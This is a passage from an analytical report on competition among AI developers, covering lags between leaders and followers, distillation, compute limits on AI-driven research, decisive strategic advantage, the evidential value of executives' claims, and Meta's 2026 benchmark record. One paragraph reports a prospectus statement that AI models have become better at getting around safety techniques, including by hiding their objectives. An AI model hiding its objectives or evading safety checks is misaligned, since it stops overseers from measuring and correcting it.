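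Google's position in 2026 is a better sign of how fast a lead can disappear. In February it ranked first on the ECI. In July the AI researcher Nathan Lambert ranked developers by their best public model in his newsletter Interconnects, and put Google DeepMind seventh, behind Meta and two Chinese companies. Google had kept its chips and its users over those five months, and by November it ranked third on another index.

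### How far behind the followers are

Chinese developers and makers of open-weight models, two groups that largely overlap, have much less compute than the American leaders. If they can stay within a few months of the frontier, a rich company such as Google or Meta should be able to as well. Their lag is therefore a rough upper limit on how long a leader can expect to stay ahead of its closest competitors.

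Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body that tests models, found a similar lag for DeepSeek's latest model, V4 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a much shorter lag using the Artificial Analysis index.

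| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, ECI | From 2023 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
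| GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai, and the first closed model to match it | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as caught up with an earlier record-holder if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A lag of six to nine months in general ability is therefore more believable than one of three or four.

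Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, came closer than that. Lambert thought it had cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). However, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cybersecurity. SemiAnalysis gave K3 a higher overall score than Fable 5, but its staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

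It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. The lag was 8.5 months for reasoning models, about half as long as in the era before, and 4.8 months for agents. But by the time a follower matches the first model of an era, the leaders have released several better ones. Three eras is also a small sample, and the analysts chose which models and tests to include. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking", citing Epoch AI's research. But Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose slightly, from three months to four.

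If the follower's gains from copying roughly offset its shortage of compute, the two-company model predicts a lag that hardly changes over three years, even as capability rises enormously.

### DeepSeek and the spread of methods

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a follower with less compute. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and its speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as high. On the SemiAnalysis score, where the best model of the era gets 100, R1 started 12 points behind o1, and an update in May 2025 closed the gap.

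DeepSeek probably benefited from knowing that such a model was possible. Once one lab has shown this, others can commit people and chips to an idea they might otherwise have considered too risky. Epoch AI mentions a similar case in biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

The low cost of DeepSeek's models is easy to exaggerate. The company's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covers the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, but leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report. Other followers have those costs too. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. DeepSeek has also fallen further behind since January 2025, if CAISI is right that V4 Pro trailed by eight months.

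Followers also learn from published research. K3 handles long texts with a method derived from Gated Delta Networks, which were published in late 2024. Moonshot estimates that this and other changes made training K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor, K2. But OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same papers, including Moonshot's. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open-weight models. Researchers who change employers carry knowledge in both directions too. These exchanges bring competitors closer, but they don't favour the one with less compute.

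### Distillation

Distillation favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. The rival's expensive model has to answer each question only once, and the developer can reuse the answer indefinitely.

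DeepSeek's experiments with its own models suggest what distillation can achieve. R1 scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 72% on GPQA Diamond, the expert-written science questions. A much smaller, 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 93% in mathematics but only 49% in science. Distillation seems to pass on a narrow skill more easily than broad knowledge. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

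The American government considers distillation far more important than that. In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing AI secrets on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. It says the companies got around regional bans through resellers known as "transfer stations", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

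The advisory presents much more evidence that the companies collected data than that the data made their models good. It doesn't estimate how much worse the models would have been without distillation. Some of its dates are also hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek distilled models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of the distilled models it lists, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, in which case the stated period is wrong.

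The agencies' most disputed claim is that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the data probably had no effect, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. He explains that distilled answers mostly help early on, when a developer first teaches a model a new domain. A great deal of reinforcement learning follows, and distillation has mattered less as that stage has grown. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing site Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones.

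None of the parties is neutral. Lambert has built open-weight models himself, and the American agencies want to protect an American lead. China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusation in July and claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In Reuters' reporting, an American official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

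Lambert's argument about timing is convincing for Fable 5 and K3, but Moonshot could still have learned a lot from older models. Distillation probably gives followers a substantial head start on a new skill, but they have to do most of the remaining work themselves.

The effect on future leads should soon be easier to see. The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that this crackdown and export controls on chips could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If they fall that far behind, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible, but if they keep up despite both, distillation can't have been the main reason for their progress.

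### "We Have No Moat"

The view that nobody can keep a lead in AI became popular in May 2023, when SemiAnalysis published a Google engineer's leaked memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is an advantage that protects a company from competitors. The parameters of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked two months earlier, and volunteers were improving it quickly on cheap hardware. The engineer concluded that open-source developers would outcompete both Google and OpenAI.

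He was right that secrecy would not keep competitors away for long. Every estimate in the table above puts open-weight models within months of the frontier. His prediction that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model when free ones of comparable quality existed has been much less accurate. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026, a month after K3 appeared. He could answer that the free models have never been quite comparable, and the preference for Fable 5 among SemiAnalysis' own staff supports that, but it would mean that a lead of a few months is worth a great deal of money.

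The memo also favoured small models that people could improve cheaply over enormous ones. Small models do catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. But the memo was wrong about the frontier itself, where K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and well-funded companies make the best open-weight models.

The engineer named Meta as the one clear winner because so many outsiders were improving its model for free. Three years later, the strongest open-weight models came from Moonshot and Z.ai, and Meta had released Muse Spark without publishing its parameters. Having the most popular open-weight model in 2023 did not give Meta a lasting lead, even in open-weight models.

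### When AI does the research

A lead might grow if a better model speeds up work on its successor. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and expected it to become much larger within a few years.

Faster research wouldn't lengthen the lag by itself. If a follower gets an equally good AI researcher six months after the leader, its research speeds up by the same amount six months later, so the ratio of their capabilities widens but the lag stays at six months. The lag would grow if the leader kept its best model for internal use, because followers could then neither distil it nor see what was possible. It would also grow if the companies had unequal compute, since each could run only as many AI researchers as its chips allowed. Today a lab with few chips can partly compensate with talented people. If AI did all the research, a lab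 with ten times the compute could have ten times the researchers as well. That would hurt DeepSeek or Moonshot far more than the leading American labs, whose compute was fairly similar at the end of 2025.

Research also needs compute for experiments, which could limit how much AI researchers speed things up. Economists represent this with a formula that combines research labour L, whether human or AI, with compute K:

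research progress = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose both start at 1, so progress does too, and AI then supplies unlimited labour while compute stays fixed. If ρ is zero or higher, progress has no limit. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero and progress can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). This ceiling is about 6 times the original speed when ρ is −0.4, and 32 times when ρ is −0.2.

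Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could readily replace compute. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found that it couldn't, which implies a ceiling. Four companies and one decade provide too little data to settle even whether ρ is positive or negative. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued the same year that limited compute probably wouldn't stop such an acceleration early on, but might later.

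If there is a low ceiling on how much a leader can speed up its research without more chips, rivals would stay closer together. If the ceiling is high or doesn't exist, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in capability before the follower reached the same point.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the most extreme form of this possibility in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". He argued that whether one project could gain it depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through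 it together and none is likely to dominate. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen.

By this reasoning, today's lags of a few months would be decisive in a takeoff of six weeks, but not in one of five years. A lab with superior AI would also need time to turn it into power over factories, armies and governments, and a state that felt threatened could seize the lab or attack its data centres first. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy paper from the research organisation RAND that lists whether a decisive advantage is possible among five main uncertainties about superintelligence. RAND reasons that if capabilities spread too easily, no single actor could use AI to dictate terms to the world.

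Companies have begun to discuss the scenario openly. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees about three possible outcomes. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", meaning the chips its competitors need. Zuckerberg hopes that several frontier labs will keep one another in check, which would be impossible in that outcome. They can do so only if takeoff is slow enough, or knowledge spreads fast enough, for the other labs to stay close to the leader.

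## What a company's own statement is worth as evidence

In June 2025, when Zuckerberg called Meta uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence, he was recruiting researchers and explaining a reorganisation to staff whose last model had disappointed. He had good reasons to make the claim whether or not it was true. Its value as evidence depends on how likely he would have been to make it if it were false.

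### When a claim carries no information

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose six companies are competing, exactly one is best placed to build superintelligence, and a listener knows nothing else about them. Each company then has a 1 in 6 chance of being the best placed, or odds of 1 to 5. The figures below are invented to illustrate how differently three kinds of evidence can affect that chance.

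| Evidence | Chance if the company is best placed | Chance if it isn't | Resulting chance that it is best placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its chief executive calls it uniquely positioned | 90% | 90% | 17% |
| It spends record sums on chips | 95% | 80% | 19% |
| Its model leads all the others in independent tests | 60% | 8% | 60% |

The chief executive's statement doesn't change the probability that his company is the best placed, because he would have said the same thing whether or not it was. The test result is informative because only one company can lead. If the best-placed company leads 60% of the time, the other five share the remaining 40%.

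Executives' admissions are better evidence than their boasts, because executives usually have little reason to admit a weakness that isn't real. Suleyman said that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on the path to the frontier, and Zuckerberg implied in his memo that Meta hadn't reached it.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable" (Farrell 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). Zuckerberg's claim fits this description well, because he gave up nothing to make it, it didn't commit Meta to anything, and "uniquely positioned" is too vague to check. Cheap talk conveys no information if the speaker always wants the same response from the listener (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course). Zuckerberg wanted excellent researchers to join Meta regardless of its prospects.

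*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want some of the same things. Meta's staff had good reason to believe Zuckerberg when he wrote that Wang would be chief AI officer, because he and they both needed people to know whom they worked for. The memo could therefore be reliable about roles at Meta even if it was nearly worthless as evidence of which company would win the race to superintelligence.

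Farrell's 1987 paper shows that when an industry has room for only one firm, potential entrants can use cheap talk to partly settle which of them enters. A company might also, then, call itself the only one able to build superintelligence in the hope that others will give up. If Zuckerberg hoped for that, it didn't work, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept expanding.

A listener can also ask someone with a different bias, as the *Cheap Talk* entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics recommends. The entry adds that the more biased an expert is, the noisier the information. Musk competes with Google, so his remark that Google was the top contender in AI is better evidence for the company than Pichai's claim that it was uniquely positioned.

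### Costly signals

A speaker can be more convincing by doing something expensive, if it would cost more for a speaker whose claim was false. Spence (1973) worked out this condition in *Job Market Signaling* for workers whose employers can't observe how productive they are. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones ½.

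Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so he doesn't get the education. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 for the same gain, so he does, and employers can tell the two apart even if the education teaches nothing useful. If education cost them both the same, either both would get it or neither would, and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

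Heavy capital spending only partly meets this condition. A chip costs Meta the same whether or not Meta is best placed to build superintelligence, but Zuckerberg would expect a larger return if it is. Planning to spend $145 billion in a year is therefore good evidence that he believes in the project, but poor evidence that he is right. He presumably also believed in virtual worlds when Meta invested in them. A company can also spend that much because it is afraid of falling behind, and several are spending on this scale at once.

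Buying chips is weaker evidence of a company's confidence than the price suggests, because the company can get some of the money back by leasing them out. SpaceX earns billions of dollars by leasing its chips to Anthropic and Google.

Meta's pay offers show how much it valued the researchers. The researchers' decisions might be more revealing, since they had worked inside a rival. But the money makes those decisions hard to interpret, because someone who leaves OpenAI for $300 million may still think OpenAI will win.

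A released model is different because a company that lacks the ability can't produce one, however much it spends, and outsiders can test it. That makes it closer to proof than to a signal, as long as the company releases the version it submitted for testing, which Meta didn't do with Llama 4. Even then, the model is evidence of what the company could do recently and doesn't settle who will reach superintelligence.

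### Promises that attract money and staff

Statements about a technology's future can also change that future. Scholars in the sociology of expectations, among them Harro van Lente and Mads Borup, study how this happens. A promise attracts money and staff, and once enough people have committed themselves, others treat the promise as a target they have to meet. Moore's law is the usual example. Gordon Moore forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers later planned their work around the forecast, partly for fear that their competitors would meet it without them, and this helped keep it true for decades.

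Zuckerberg's claim may have become slightly truer in this way, if it persuaded anyone to join. SpaceX relies much more on belief, because investors who accept its story about data centres in orbit give it the money to try to build them. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) pointed out that the company's share offering depended far more on expected growth than on the existing business. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and hoped for a valuation of $1.75 trillion, about 94 times that revenue.

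This effect has limits. Every leading developer makes promises, and a researcher can work for only one developer at a time. The promises may bring more people and money into AI without putting any company ahead. Belief also can't make a product succeed if people don't want it, as Meta found with its virtual worlds.

### Superintelligence talk as a bid for authority

Some critics think talk of superintelligence is mainly about power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology make themselves look like humanity's indispensable guardians. He argues that this role requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions by a small group, and that it draws governments' attention away from existing harms, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers.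 He also notes that people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the twentieth century. In his view, such a date is close enough to justify investment now but far enough away to delay accountability.

O'Sullivan mainly criticises Altman, Musk and Anthropic. The argument fits Zuckerberg less well, since he worries more about centralised control than about catastrophe. But he similarly presents Meta as the company that will save people from having superintelligence controlled by someone else.

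A self-interested statement can still be sincere and accurate. Drug companies profit from saying that their drugs work, and many of the drugs do work. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI wasn't announced until ten months later, so he can't have adopted that view to sell ChatGPT.

Progress since the essay appeared is another reason not to treat the subject as speculation. METR's 50% time horizon rose from about two hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to roughly 17 hours for an Anthropic model the following April. Bold forecasts attracted some of the money that paid for this progress, as O'Sullivan would expect, but that money would have bought much less if the methods hadn't worked.

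O'Sullivan is more convincing when he criticises the step from "this is coming" to "so trust us with it". A forecast that superintelligence is near could be correct without being evidence that any particular company will or should build it.

### Puffery, facts and forecasts in US law

American securities law penalizes some false statements, which gives investors more reason to trust the kinds of statements it covers, but it does little about vague optimism. Courts usually dismiss claims over "puffery", meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it, and they have often treated phrases such as "well positioned" as puffery. Investors who sued over Zuckerberg's memo would probably lose for this reason alone.

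False statements of fact in a prospectus are much riskier. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood or left out something needed to keep it from misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Opinions get more protection. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine its basis.

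The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 separately protects a listed company's forward-looking statements, such as forecasts, in investor lawsuits if the company gives meaningful warnings with them, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew they were false. Meta can use this protection when it forecasts its progress in AI to investors. But the act excludes initial public offerings, so SpaceX and Anthropic can't use it for the forecasts in their prospectuses. Under an older doctrine, courts may still reject a lawsuit over those forecasts if the prospectus gave specific warnings about the risk in question.

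The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, has acted against false claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled with the SEC for a total of $400,000, according to Carrier Management (2024). Delphia had said in SEC filings, in a press release and on its website that it fed clients' data into its AI, according to ITPro's *Companies face hefty penalties for product hype*. It also claimed it could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC objected to this claim, which sounds like puffery, because Delphia didn't have the technology it was describing.

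Individuals can also face criminal charges. Global Relay's *SEC and SDNY signal eyes on AI-washing fraud* reports that both the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Ilit Raz, founder of the AI recruitment start-up Joonko, with fraud. These cases concerned what a company already had or did. An AI developer that exaggerates its chances of building superintelligence is much harder to catch, because nobody can yet show that it was wrong.

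### SpaceX's promises and its risk factors

A prospectus contains both a sales pitch and a list of risks, so readers can check one against the other. The table compares the two in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Subject | Sales pitch | Risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in orbit | SpaceX has already solved the hardest part of developing the satellites | Nobody has ever operated AI computing in orbit, or tried to |
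| Rockets | The reusable Starship puts SpaceX in a position to launch about a million metric tons a year | The satellites need full reusability to make economic sense at scale, and Starship may not achieve it |
| Chips | A project with Tesla and Intel aims to make a terawatt of computing hardware a year | SpaceX needs far more chips than it can get now, and neither partner has to stay in the project |
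| Competitors | Its compute, Grok and live data from X give it a significant strategic advantage | Some AI competitors have more money, better technical resources or more data |
| Market | $28.5 trillion, of which $26.5 trillion is in AI | The estimate may be wrong |

Most of these statements don't strictly contradict each other. SpaceX might have solved the hardest part of something nobody has tried, but it is difficult to see how it could know which part is hardest.

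A claim's wording also affects how much weight it deserves. SpaceX puts "we believe" in front of its claim to be uniquely positioned, which makes it an opinion, but omits those words when it calls itself the only company that has "already accomplished the key technical challenges" of turning communications satellites into computing satellites. The second claim is closer to a statement of fact, so SpaceX takes a greater legal risk by making it, and it deserves somewhat more weight. However, SpaceX's bylaws require arbitration for certain shareholder disputes, which may make it harder for investors to bring a case.

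Companies have reasons besides honesty to list risk factors in a filing. The law requires them, and they also protect the company from later lawsuits, as Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) explains. A cautious lawyer will list every danger that comes to mind, so a general warning that a project might fail is almost as easy to make as a boast. The length of the list isn't a good guide either. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's when it went public.

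Specific admissions are more useful. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". This admission weakens Anthropic's case for being uniquely trustworthy, and the company had no commercial reason to make it up.

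Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic was. Nolan calls its disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz thinks it downplayed the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Both can be right because they use different standards. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI "could pose" existential risks, which is extraordinary compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan gives as a 10 to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

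## How Meta's claim fared from June 2025 to December 2026

Zuckerberg's claim can't be checked as he worded it, because nobody has built superintelligence and he gave no date. But if Meta was better placed than its rivals in June 2025, its models should probably have overtaken theirs later. Meta's models came within two points of first place on one major index in October 2026, but by early December they were well behind again.

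### Forecasts that could have failed

The memo suggests three forecasts, from the easiest to the hardest:

- Meta reaches the frontier within about a year, so around the middle of 2026.
- A Meta model takes first place on an independent index of general capability by December 2026.
- Meta then keeps first place for six months.

Only the forecast about reaching the frontier is Zuckerberg's own. The other two follow loosely from the claim that Meta is better placed than anyone else. A company could be the most likely eventual winner and still trail after eighteen months, so missing those two forecasts would weaken the claim without refuting it. Six months is arbitrary, but shorter leads often result from the order in which companies release their models.

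In the memo, Zuckerberg also promised two more versions of Llama. Artificial Analysis described Muse Spark, from April 2026, as Meta's first new release since Llama 4, so Meta had published neither of the promised versions by then.

A prediction market would put a price on each forecast. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if, say, a Meta model is first on a named index on 5 December 2026, and nothing otherwise. A price of 8 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 8%. Someone who believes it is 30% can buy at 8 cents and expect to make 22 cents per contract, so people who take Zuckerberg's claim seriously could profit if they are right. In 2025 the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi ran markets on which company would have the best model at the end of a month, and used the Arena ranking to settle them.

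Such a contract has to define what "uniquely positioned" leaves vague, including whether a model counts if only the developer's partners can use it and what happens if the testing firm changes its index. Both questions came up with Meta's models in 2026. A market on superintelligence itself would work badly because there is no agreed test to settle it and a trader might wait decades to be paid.

Forecasters can also keep score without money. The usual measure is the Brier score:

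Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% gets 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. For forecasts of a quantity, one can measure the error directly. Epoch AI did this for a survey about 2025, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, the same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low.

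### Company leaders' record on AI

Company leaders have forecast AI progress better than their incentives would suggest. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts against events. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd thinks someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

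AI advanced faster in mathematics than most researchers expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd has a stake in this conclusion, because critics had accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he scored his own forecasts too, and the ones that clearly missed had also predicted slower progress than occurred. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

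His review is about how fast AI improves, and it gives no reason to trust a chief executive's prediction of which company will be ahead. It is more relevant to Zuckerberg's timetable for catching up. With the same allowance, "the next year or so" could mean one to three years.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta started far behind. Its Llama 4 Maverick and Scout models scored 18 and 13 on the Artificial Analysis index when they came out in April 2025. On 8 April 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Spark at 52, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the jump came from adding reasoning, which the Llama 4 models lacked.

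Muse Spark's fourth-place ranking slightly overstated its ability at agentic work. On GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office work that uses Elo ratings like those in chess, it scored 1427 to GPT-5.4's 1676. By the standard Elo formula, that gap means graders would prefer GPT-5.4's work about four times in five. Google's model scored lower than Meta's, at 1320.

From July, Meta released a stronger model about once a month. The table compares each model with the leader at the time. Artificial Analysis revised its index repeatedly, so scores can be compared only within a row.

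| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Leader | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 (60) | 9 |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 (61) | 7 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3, preview version | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 (66) | 4 |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | 2 |
| 27 October, new index | Muse Wonder Full | 50 at most | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | 8 or more |
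| Early December | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | 21 |

Much of the improvement came in agentic work, where Muse Spark had been weak. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that version 1.2 gained 260 Elo points on GDPval-AA in a month and rose to fifth on that test. Version 1.2 also tied Meta with SpaceXAI for third among American labs.

In September only two models, both Anthropic's, scored higher than the preview of Muse Spark 1.3, which only Meta's partners could use. Counting that preview, Meta was second among companies by one point. The version on general release scored 61, and Artificial Analysis listed it as tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6. Two days later OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was in second place.

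Muse Wonder Full came closer still. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that it scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. The standard Muse Wonder, the version Meta sells to developers through its API, scored 52.

That position lasted fifteen days, until Artificial Analysis launched version 5.0 of its index on 27 October, with several new or harder tests. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Anthropic and OpenAI now held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can't have scored more than 50. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full grew from two points to at least eight because the tests had changed.

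Rivals' releases then widened the gap by about seven points. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra 62, five points above Astra's predecessor. It listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Meta's November release, Muse Ember, was a small, cheap model that scored 36.

By early December, Artificial Analysis' *Meta* listed Muse Wonder as Meta's best model, with 44 points, and did not list Muse Wonder Full. If Muse Wonder Full scored between 44 and its October ceiling of 50, Meta was 15 to 21 points behind Anthropic and at best fourth among developers.

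Meta did better on price. In September the general release of Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task, and no model scoring 59 or more cost less. *Meta Sparks A Price War* had already described Meta as a "low-cost, high-value competitor" after version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found the same pattern among lower-scoring models, where Ember costs $0.14 per task and Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the same score, costs $0.41.

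Muse Wonder doesn't fit this pattern. At its highest setting it costs $6.95 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 in October for $1.27. It is also hard to infer much about Meta's technology from its low prices. They could come from efficient models, or Meta, which has large advertising profits, could be accepting a thin margin to win customers.

### Meta's comparisons and outside tests

Meta was fairly modest about Muse Spark. In its April announcement, Meta claimed "competitive performance" and admitted gaps in coding and long agentic tasks, where Artificial Analysis also found the model weak. But on Humanity's Last Exam, Meta reported 58% and Artificial Analysis 39.9%. Both figures can be accurate, because Meta's came from a mode in which several agents work on a question in parallel. Comparing Meta's 58% with the 41.6% that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-5.4 would, however,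 wrongly put Muse Spark ahead.

Meta made bolder claims in October. It published benchmarks on which the Wonder models matched or beat the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alexandr Wang told Fried that they were "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world". Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that Meta had reached the frontier. Outside tests that week largely supported these claims. Muse Wonder Full beat GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Forlini reports that the testing firm Vals AI ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other benchmarks.

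Meta also told Fried that the models do especially well on unfamiliar tasks. The new index was a reasonable check on this because it added a coding test that launched the same day and relied more on private questions. Muse Wonder Full lost at least six points, while Opus 5.5 lost none and GPT-6 Astra gained four. This is evidence against Meta's claim, but not strong evidence, because the new version also gives half its weight to coding and science, where the model may be weaker than at office work. The model came first on GDP.pdf, the test of questions about long documents.

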